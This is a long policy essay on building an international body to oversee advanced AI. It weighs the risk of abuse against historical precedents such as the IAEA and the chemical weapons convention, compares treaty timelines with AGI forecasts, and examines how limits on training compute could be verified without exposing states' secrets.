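A body that could stop AI development anywhere would need to know where the world's advanced chips are and what they are used for, and have the power to shut them down. Whoever controlled the body could halt a rival's project on a pretext and let a friend's continue. If the body also ran the only permitted laboratory, as in the MAGIC proposal, its directors might control the most capable AI in existence. People can flee an oppressive government and other states can resist it, but neither option works well against a worldwide monopoly.

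States have misused international bodies with much less power than a standing AI oversight body would have. Several governments have used Interpol's wanted notices to pursue political opponents abroad. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying on the Iraqi government, as American officials acknowledged in 1999. The spying made Iraq's complaints about the inspectors much easier to believe.

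Supporters of oversight answer that power over AI is already concentrating without an international body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that the world was seeing "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals, as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, named concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control as three threats that require international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without an international body, member states would have no vote over a company that built a far superior system first.

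Designers can also separate the power to inspect from the power to halt a project. The IAEA may inspect a reactor but cannot switch it off. An AI agency could work the same way, with mixed teams of inspectors from rival states and a separate vote of governments before any project is halted.

Each added veto makes a halt harder to abuse, but also makes a justified halt less likely. If five states each hold a veto, and each would independently support a justified halt four times out of five, all five will agree only 0.8<sup>5</sup> of the time, or about 33 percent. With two vetoes, the figure is 64 percent. The replies to the case against a standing body don't answer this objection, which is a serious problem for MAGIC and for any treaty that relies on a worldwide off-switch. It applies much less to an inspectorate that can only inspect and report.

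### What opponents would accept

The US government comes closest to rejecting every international body, since it voted against even the UN's scientific panel, but it accepts some oversight at home. Kratsios told the Council that his government worked with leading laboratories on testing new models, had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws and had clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. He wants other governments to build their own expertise and share what works, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The voluntary White House accord and the new channel with China for AI incidents fit this approach. Washington evidently agrees that some AI dangers cross borders, but it prefers to address them bilaterally with rivals.

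Russia's position leaves slightly more room for international work. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that the Russian delegate told the Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that governments should hold talks by consensus. Under consensus, any participant could block a decision.

China does not reject all international oversight bodies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and its foreign ministry calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. But neither statement includes a promise to let inspectors into China's data centres, and a government can support UN talks while keeping inspectors out.

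Critics outside government mostly object to particular powers that an international body might have. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against limits on development, and Gomez argues against rules that the leading companies write for everyone else. Either argument could be consistent with a scientific panel or a shared system for reporting incidents.

Amodei suggested to the Council that states start with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such agreements might attract some governments that reject a regulator, but he also asked for ways to verify what states do, which again raises the question of inspectors. The American alternative avoids that question but offers little to countries harmed by someone else's mistake. Sharing best practices might have helped Australia notice the intruder on its website sooner, but it would not have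 given Australian officials a right to examine the OpenAI system that sent it.

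## How much time is there to build a body?

An international body for AI would take years to go from being proposed in a leader's speech to having a trained staff. Glenn estimates "ten, twenty, or more years" to ratify a treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for AI that handles new problems about as well as people do, and to set up a system that enforces it. He cites no evidence for the figure. He compares it with the view of some experts that AGI might arrive within ten to twenty years. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a collection of expert opinions, allows for AGI arriving in less than ten.

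Glenn takes such a long estimate as a reason to start immediately, but someone who expects powerful AI by 2030 could decide to abandon treaties and work on national law instead.

### How long earlier bodies took

The table gives the founding dates of five earlier arrangements. The chemical weapons body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects plants under the 1993 convention.

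| Body or treaty | Official start | Agreement | In force or at work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's speech to the UN, December 1953 | Statute approved, October 1956 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Chemical weapons body | Working group in Geneva, March 1980 | Convention signed, January 1993 | Convention in force, April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |
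| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Negotiations in Geneva, January 1994 | Treaty signed, September 1996 | Not in force | Almost 33 years so far |
| Financial Stability Board | G20 summit, November 2008 | G20 summit, April 2009 | First meeting, June 2009 | 7 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Leaders' pledge at the UN, September 2024 | Resolution, August 2025 | Members appointed, February 2026 | 17 months |

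When to start counting is partly a matter of choice. Diplomats had discussed chemical weapons in Geneva since the late 1960s, and the Financial Stability Board took over the staff and some of the work of an older forum. Still, only the chemical weapons body took an amount of time within Glenn's range, and the IAEA took less than half his minimum.

But the IAEA's date is that of its statute, and its inspectors made their first visit only in 1962, to a small research reactor in Norway. The model agreement that opened all of a country's nuclear material to inspection came about seventeen years after Eisenhower's speech. The chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, began work within weeks of their convention taking effect, because a preparatory commission had been recruiting and training them since 1993. The two bodies took about equally long to become able to carry out broad inspections.

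So Glenn's estimate is too high for founding a body but about right for one with wide rights of inspection. It may even be too low for the latter, since states finished the text of the test-ban treaty but have never brought it into force.

The two quickest bodies in the table needed no treaty and cannot make a member do anything. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has moved fairly fast even with a founding agreement. In July 2026, a year after China proposed it, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). But China says the organization is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, which requires much less of members than opening their data centres. How quickly a body can be set up seems to depend more on its powers than on its subject.

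### When the systems might arrive

AI forecasters disagree partly because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. Its forecasts draw on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, the group took that length to be doubling every four to four and a half months. Daniel Kokotajlo then thought the automated coder was as likely as not to arrive by about mid-2028, while Eli Lifland thought the same of about mid-2030.

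An automated coder could write excellent software but still choose poor experiments or be useless at running a hospital, so it would fall short of AGI. It matters to overseers because AI companies could use it to build the next model faster. Britain's AI Security Institute is worried about the step after that, in which AI improves itself without people. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, published on 30 November 2026, the institute wrote that this step "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also wrote that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work for much more capable systems. The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about the speed of change, but its letter gives overseers a reason to prepare for the automated coder as well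 as for AGI.

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, publishes forecasts for two kinds of general AI. "Weakly general AI" must pass tests that include a short conversation in which it passes for human, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. In late July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028. The "first general AI system" must meet a harder standard, which includes a two-hour conversation with expert judges and controlling a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The median forecast for that was October 2032. A system could be very dangerous without being able to build the car, so even this date may be too late for an overseer to use as a deadline.

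The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a stricter definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In a survey in April and May 2026, its expert panel gave a median chance of 80 percent that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Combining the experts' two medians gives very roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. However, the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

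In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published on AI. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that science continued without major disruption. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. The 2023 forecast for the full automation of every occupation, rather than every task, was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same outcome, so the answers evidently depend heavily on wording. The survey is also old for this field.

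I would therefore not average these dates.

### Two paces against the forecasts

If governments begin formal work on a body in January 2027 and move as fast as the IAEA's founders did, its statute would come into force in August 2030. At the pace of the chemical weapons talks, they would finish in about February 2044.

| Forecast | Median | Body founded in August 2030 | Body founded in early 2044 |
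|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | 2 years late | 15 years late |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | August 2028 | 2 years late | 15 years late |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | Mid-2030 | Slightly late | 13 years late |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | 2 years early | 11 years late |
| Machines better at every task (AI Impacts) | 2047 | 16 years early | 3 years early |
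| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 2050 | 19 years early | 6 years early |

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, the dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If governments waited for that summit before starting to build an institution, the IAEA's faster pace would take them to July 2031. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act.

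The August 2030 column is also too optimistic, because it includes the time needed for a statute but not the time needed to get inspectors working. At the IAEA's pace, the first inspection would take place around 2035. An agency could therefore legally exist before the Metaculus date of October 2032 but have no inspectors to send when the system appeared.

Medians hide a further problem. A body that opens on the median date of a forecast has, by the forecaster's own reckoning, an even chance of being late. A government would hardly accept those odds for a flood barrier. The AI Impacts survey shows how much difference this makes, because its combined forecast also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be better at every task by 2027. If the probability rises in a straight line from 10 percent in 2027 to 50 percent in 2047, it reaches:

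10 + 40 × (2044 − 2027) ÷ 20 = 44 percent

by 2044. The slow body beats the survey's median by three years and still has a 44 percent chance of being late. For a body founded in August 2030, the same line gives about 17 percent. The straight line is only an approximation, but any reasonable curve between those two points would leave a large risk.

These odds assume one of the slowest forecasts. On Kokotajlo's forecast, even the fast body is more likely than not to be late. Negotiating a treaty at the usual speed therefore makes sense only for governments that are fairly confident general AI is decades away, and few of these forecasters seem to be. Governments without that confidence need a way to gain time.

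### Building the machinery before the treaty

Work on monitoring a nuclear test ban began long before the treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal. The group's job was to work out how countries could cooperate to detect underground nuclear tests, and it had no mandate to negotiate a ban.

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and analysts locate the source by comparing when the waves reach different seismic stations. They can often distinguish a bomb from an earthquake because an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose first waves are equally strong. A small test might be lost in the noise at any one station, so the experts needed a network and common rules for recording and sharing data.

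The experts designed a monitoring system on paper and then tested it. They kept working when Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a test ban in talks from 1977 to 1980. In 1984, stations in 37 countries exchanged measurements for about two months. In a second large trial in 1991, stations in 34 countries sent fuller recordings to data centres in Australia, Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United States. A third, more ambitious trial began in January 1995 and ran continuously, with one main data centre near Washington.

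When full negotiations opened in 1994, diplomats already had a tested design for seismic monitoring. They completed the treaty in under three years. A preparatory commission then took over the work and added sensors for underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles. Most of the more than 300 planned stations and laboratories are running, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

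The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty operates even though the treaty is not in force. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China. Until the treaty enters into force, the network can report a suspicious tremor, but nobody has the right under the treaty to inspect the site.

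This is the best way to gain time, though it would be harder for AI than it was for seismology. A seismic station in one country can detect a nuclear test in another, but a data centre sends out no comparable signal that reveals what its chips are computing. The physics of earthquakes also stayed the same for the eighteen years between the group's creation and the negotiations. A method for testing AI models may be out of date in months, so technicians would have to keep revising it.

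Some of the groundwork for AI oversight has begun. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026 (Government.nl, 2026), governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Britain's AI Security Institute will propose new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

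Rehearsals would be an inexpensive next step. Two governments could each report an invented AI incident to the other and time the reply. A company could volunteer one data centre and let foreign technicians try to match the chips there to its computing records. Either exercise would probably expose mistakes that a drafting committee would miss.

The United States has the most AI companies but spends little on such work. Its counterpart to Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

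### Acting after a shock

Governments can move quickly when they are frightened. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, and it came into force that October. G20 leaders agreed to create the Financial Stability Board less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

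In both cases, though, officials had something to build on. The IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting accidents, and it could host the talks. The financial board had its predecessor's secretariat. Much of the technical work predated the shock that created the political will.

AI had its own shock in July 2026 with the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments' public response began slowly and then grew. On 16 September, Guterres listed "runaway artificial intelligence" first among three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Call for Control followed five days later, and the Security Council met that same week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

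More statements followed in November, and some of the details were disappointing. The Paris declaration supports "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". That is weaker than the Call for Control, which at least asked states to explore an institution. But the weaker wording attracted more powerful signatories. Besides France, the Dutch government's list includes Britain and Japan, which the Canadian list omitted.

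*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked a means of enforcement. That criticism is fair if the text is meant as the foundation of an oversight body. The text is more useful as a list of things for companies to do, because developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

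Washington and Beijing had not opened their channel by mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After Chernobyl, states adopted the convention and brought it into force in little more time than has already passed since the Hugging Face break-in.

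Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That may matter for how weapons are used, but it does not create an oversight body.

Carney was also in Shenzhen. He said it was "past time" for global frameworks and wanted governments at least to develop monitoring methods and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. His minister Evan Solomon was already discussing a safety organisation with other governments in September, The Canadian Press reported, but on 3 December he still would not confirm that the stability board would exist.

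By early December, almost five months after the break-in, governments had produced two declarations and an agreement to talk, but no new body in response. Countries signed the founding agreement of China's organisation only days after the break-in, but they had been preparing it for a year, so it does not count as a response.

It is a little early to call this a failure. If governments matched the time between Lehman's collapse and the G20's decision, they would have until the end of January 2027. New incidents are also keeping attention on the subject. Solomon spoke days after an attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, according to Global News. Burnham said Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

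But relying on shocks is a poor plan by itself. It works only if the first serious accident is bad enough to make governments act but not so bad that they can't. Politicians may also respond only to the kind of accident they have just seen. After a wave of cyberattacks, they might create a good cyber defence office with no expertise in automated AI research. A government that wants an oversight body should have a draft ready for ministers to use when they suddenly want one.

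### Slowing development

The remaining way to gain time is to delay the systems. Amodei has argued for this since September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and hopes to gain an "extra year or two". Employees of AI companies have also argued for pacing, in a letter of their own. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei's November sequel sets out principles for legislation that include testing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

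A slowdown of one or two years would move Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder, shown in the table, from mid-2030 to mid-2031 or mid-2032. By then, the statute of a fast-moving body would already be in force. Kokotajlo's median would move to mid-2030 at the latest, so the body would still be slightly late. A body that took seventeen years to build would be too late on both forecasts, even with the slowdown. A slowdown is therefore valuable mainly to governments that are already building a body, and others could easily waste it.

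Slowing down would also give researchers time to work on safety techniques and evaluators time to catch up with the models they already have. These are good reasons to slow down even if no international body ever exists.

The main objection to slowing down is that others may not. If Anthropic waits and a competitor does not, the competitor's model still arrives on the original date. An American law could bind every developer in the United States, but Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and is unlikely to sign a law that might cause the United States to lose. An agreement with China would solve that problem only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it. Governments would therefore already need some of the monitoring that the slowdown was meant to give them time to build.

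The problem is less circular than it looks, because a short slowdown does not need perfect monitoring. A state that cheated for a few months would gain less than one that cheated for ten years. Some employees at the few leading companies would also notice a secret project, though not many would speak up without legal protection. I think a modest, reversible slowdown among the leaders is more plausible than a long worldwide one, and it could make a difference if the body were built as quickly as the IAEA was.

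If companies kept buying chips during a slowdown, they could start much larger training runs on the day it ended. This would undo some of the delay, and overseers would face a bigger jump in ability than they would have otherwise. An agreement would have to cover how companies resume as well as when they stop.

### The price of starting too early

If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, a body founded in 2027 might be decades early. The direct cost would be small. A technical staff with the budget of Britain's institute would cost about $80 million a year, so ten unnecessary years would waste $800 million, which is less than big technology companies spend on data centres in a week.

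The other disadvantages of starting early are harder to measure. Founders might choose the wrong danger to measure, because a technology's effects are hard to predict early on (part of Collingridge's dilemma), and the staff would then defend the methods they knew. If the body's early warnings proved wrong, governments might ignore a later one that was right. States may also have limited patience for AI negotiations, and a decade of dull meetings could exhaust it.

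A review clause would limit some of this damage. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to hold a review conference about every five years, and it has a simpler procedure for changing technical lists than for amending the treaty. After attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018, members used that procedure to add Novichok agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls. They agreed to the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That would be too slow for a capability threshold. An AI treaty would need to let a technical committee revise thresholds every few months, subject to objections from governments.

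The body could also gain its powers in stages. In its first two years, it might only collect incident reports and run rehearsals. It could then inspect volunteers' data centres, but compulsory inspections would need a separate vote. The staff would gain experience before anybody depended on them, and the founding text could fix the date of the vote so that members did not postpone it indefinitely.

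Founders who still worry about making a permanent mistake could give the body an expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

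## Can limits on AI be verified without exposing secrets?

A body founded early enough would still need a way to check its members without helping them spy on one another. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why states spend enormous sums on weapons when an agreed limit would often leave both sides better off. They think the main obstacle is that inspectors would see other secrets while checking for compliance. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole answer, because a state that keeps its word can prove it by letting inspectors in.

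### The condition for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret, and a rival might respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. For a deal between them to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it. But it must not reveal so much about the first state's weak points that the rival would rather exploit them than keep the deal.

The model gives the detection requirement a precise form. Leaving aside a small discount for later gains and losses, a state will not cheat if

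[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for good behaviour and later withdraw, G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of trying.

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and c = 0.4. The right side is then 7.6, and the left side matches it when d is 0.7, so the rival needs a 70 percent chance of detection. If the secret programme could succeed a little faster, raising p to 0.25, the rival would need about 95 percent. This is a bad sign for limits on AI, because a training run lasts months, while a nuclear weapons programme usually takes years.

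Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the state under inspection (the host) can tolerate an exposure of 0.4, on a scale from 0, where the rival learns only whether the host complies, to 1, where it learns everything of military value. Full inspection of the host's data centres gives the rival the 70 percent chance of catching cheating that it requires, but exposes the host to 0.6, so the host refuses. Shorter visits may not help, because if detection falls in proportion to exposure, inspectors held to 0.4 would catch cheating only about 47 percent of the time. A device that reports only totals, such as how much computing a site did in a month, might give 70 percent at an exposure of 0.3. Both sides could accept that without trusting each other any more than before.

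In practice nobody can measure exposure this precisely, and a host has reason to exaggerate it. The model also assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. This assumption suits missiles better than AI, where an odd pattern of power use could have many harmless explanations.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, whose government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This fear was reasonable, since American intelligence did use inspections as cover. But because of the obstruction, inspectors could never reassure the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003.

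Other arms control agreements were more successful because monitoring exposed less. The great powers limited battleships between the world wars because spies could watch shipyards and no country had to admit inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stood at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out, without needing to tour the production halls.

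How much exposure a government will tolerate can also change. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership transitions and social unrest can make agreements possible. During such periods, states that expected deception have sometimes taken a calculated risk and accepted intensive verification.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why monitoring exposes more in some technologies than in others. Distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, determines how much damage the monitoring does.

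| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: spies, or inspections with tight limits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections that states accept | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: almost no agreements |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. States accept inspectors anyway, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the host's tanks, ships or other industries. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would also expose other secrets. Five of the 24 technologies they examined fell into this zone, and the only agreement on any of them, on biological weapons,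 has serious verification problems.

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the two obstacles combine. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. In 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a good way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about other American satellites.

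AI seems to belong in the same category, since civilian and military models are hard to tell apart, and armed forces and companies are building AI into almost everything they do. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

There are some reasons to doubt that word. Their study left out technologies that only enhance other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast extends the theory beyond the cases they used to test it. The forecast matters most for rules that treat military and civilian AI differently. Inspectors would not need to know what a model is for to check a limit on the size of all training runs, though the army would have to obey that limit too.

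A technology can also move out of the dead zone. In 1964 the United States wanted inspectors at both missile bases and space launch sites, because the rockets looked alike, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets stood on well-known open pads, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections. States could try something similar with AI by keeping large training sites separate from military ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would be easy to include in plans for new data centres but expensive to apply to existing ones.

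### How big a forbidden run would be

Whether inspectors can find a secret training run depends a great deal on its size. Suppose an agreement forbids runs of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a state tries one anyway. Its chips each deliver 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, and it has 100,000 of them:

100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days

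With cooling and other equipment, each chip might need 1.5 kilowatts, so the site would draw about 150 megawatts for almost five months. That would be hard to hide from a competent intelligence service.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Estimates of the pace vary. The next table assumes that efficiency triples every year, that the run still takes 145 days and that the chips do not improve.

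| Years from now | FLOP for the same result | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 33,000 | 50 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11,000 | 17 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,700 | 6 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 | 2 MW |

After two years, the state needs about 11,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. A limit fixed at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would no longer cover the run.

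Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, who want a way to pause AI development, propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) using evaluations to adjust the computing limit. If a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests using a third of the computing, officials would cut the limit to a third of its previous level. Hausenloy and colleagues want the limit to fall over time, and this would provide a clear rule for lowering it, but inspectors would still have more and more places to visit.

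Inspection remains useful despite efficiency gains, because the largest sites can use those gains too. The most capable new models would probably still come from these sites, and smaller sites would gain the same abilities later. Monitoring the largest sites would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps a few years. The delay is valuable if governments use the time, but a state that wants to permanently prevent anyone from having an ability needs more than a compute limit.

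### Watching from outside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) divides verification into three tasks: locating the chips, making sure they are not used for large-scale training, and certifying what models can do. Governments can do part of the first task without anyone's permission.

Satellite images, including infrared images that show heat, can reveal where a large data centre is but little else about it, and rivals already take such images of each other. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to plan inspections, and that a private group used commercial ones to spot new tunnelling at a Chinese nuclear test site. To avoid detection, a state could put its data centre underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. The 17-megawatt site in the table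 would be even easier to disguise because it would look like many others.

Electricity data are more informative. Over 145 days, the 150-megawatt site would use about 520 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who knew how much computing the chips did per unit of electricity could estimate the total computing done. That estimate would show how busy the site was, but not whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. A rival could also use a detailed power record to see when the host's military was using its computers more than usual, so monthly totals are much safer to share than minute-by-minute readings.

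The method is rather coarse. A 10 percent error in the estimate of the site's efficiency could hide 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of computing. Under the table's assumptions, that is nearly enough to repeat the forbidden run two years later. Wasil and colleagues accept that rough energy measurements may catch only large violations and that researchers still need better ways to convert such measurements into FLOP. A data centre on the grounds of a power plant might also never appear in grid data.

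Records of chip sales and shipments can show inspectors where to look. Checking them is like the inspections after the Korean War, when teams counted weapons at agreed ports of entry rather than roaming the country. The records reveal a company's capacity and possibly an army's purchases, but nothing about the company's models. American officials already check what happens to exported military equipment, so there is experience to build on.

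Smuggling is the main weakness. In the case Gomes cites, the ring moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. That is too few for a state to complete the original run in a reasonable time, but it would be enough for the equivalent run three years later. States can also use older chips or make their own.

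### Going inside

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, see how they are connected and compare both with the records. They will also see the security arrangements and may learn who the customers are. The host can cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route, as chemical weapons inspections allow. But a visit shows only what is in the building that day. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity to find out whether an unauthorised run had taken place. States could start counting chips almost at once, using methods from other fields, but they could not yet check much of what those chips had done.

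Staff are a useful source because they remember what they worked on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose interviewing employees and giving them confidential channels for reporting violations. Neither needs new technology. American financial regulators have paid informants for years. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016.

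The chance of success depends on how many people know. Suppose 60 people know about a secret run, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it:

1 − 0.98<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.70

This would be just enough to satisfy the rival in the earlier example. With 20 people, the chance falls to 33 percent. The government would pick loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real figures could be much lower. AI also makes the problem worse, because a company that leaves more of its research to AI agents needs fewer people who could talk.

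Interviews can expose company secrets, because an engineer who knows about a forbidden run also knows how the company trains its permitted models. A skilled questioner could deliberately mix questions about the two. Baker and colleagues want interview programmes to have a narrow scope and private reports. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews, because a state may stop staff from contacting inspectors on their own. Regular interviews would also protect people who do speak, since everyone on the list would have met an inspector.

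### Reports from the chips

The device that reports only totals does not yet exist in a form that rival states would accept. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to build something like it. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Network taps could copy data passing between chips and compare it with the owner's declaration. Sensors outside the chips could measure power use and other physical signals, while a separate group of trusted computers checked whether the declared work was real.

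Such a check might work as follows. The developer divides its declared training run into 10,000 segments and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which commits it to one version of events without revealing the model. The inspectors choose some segments at random. Trusted computers repeat the work on those segments and report only whether the results match. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the segments, a sample of 24 would expose it with a probability of

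1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.71

Repeating 24 of the 10,000 segments would take 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could do in about five weeks. The sensors would then be needed to show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing at the site, because an honest account of one run does not rule out a second, undeclared run.

The hard part is building equipment that both sides trust. The host has to be sure that its model will not leak through the device, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged the device to report a match. Neither China nor the United States would be reassured by a chip that wrote its own logs if the other country had designed it.

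Nuclear experts faced the same problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. An instrument measured the material behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a red or green light. The experts demonstrated prototypes, but the states never used them under an agreement.

Harack and colleagues propose that states build a data centre that both sides have examined down to the hardware, and use it to run the confidential checks. Engineers from both sides would need to work together closely. According to Hatz, a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China found that sharing complex technology took a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Verification is supposed to reduce the need for trust, yet building the equipment requires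 some. Building it together is still less risky than opening a working data centre, because engineers can examine a device before anyone connects it to a secret model.

Parts of the technology are already on the market. Some chips can check that nobody has altered their basic software and can encrypt data while working on it. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers see where their chips are. But these features protect owners from outsiders, and an inspector would also need safeguards against tampering by the owner, who has the chips in his own building and can take them apart.

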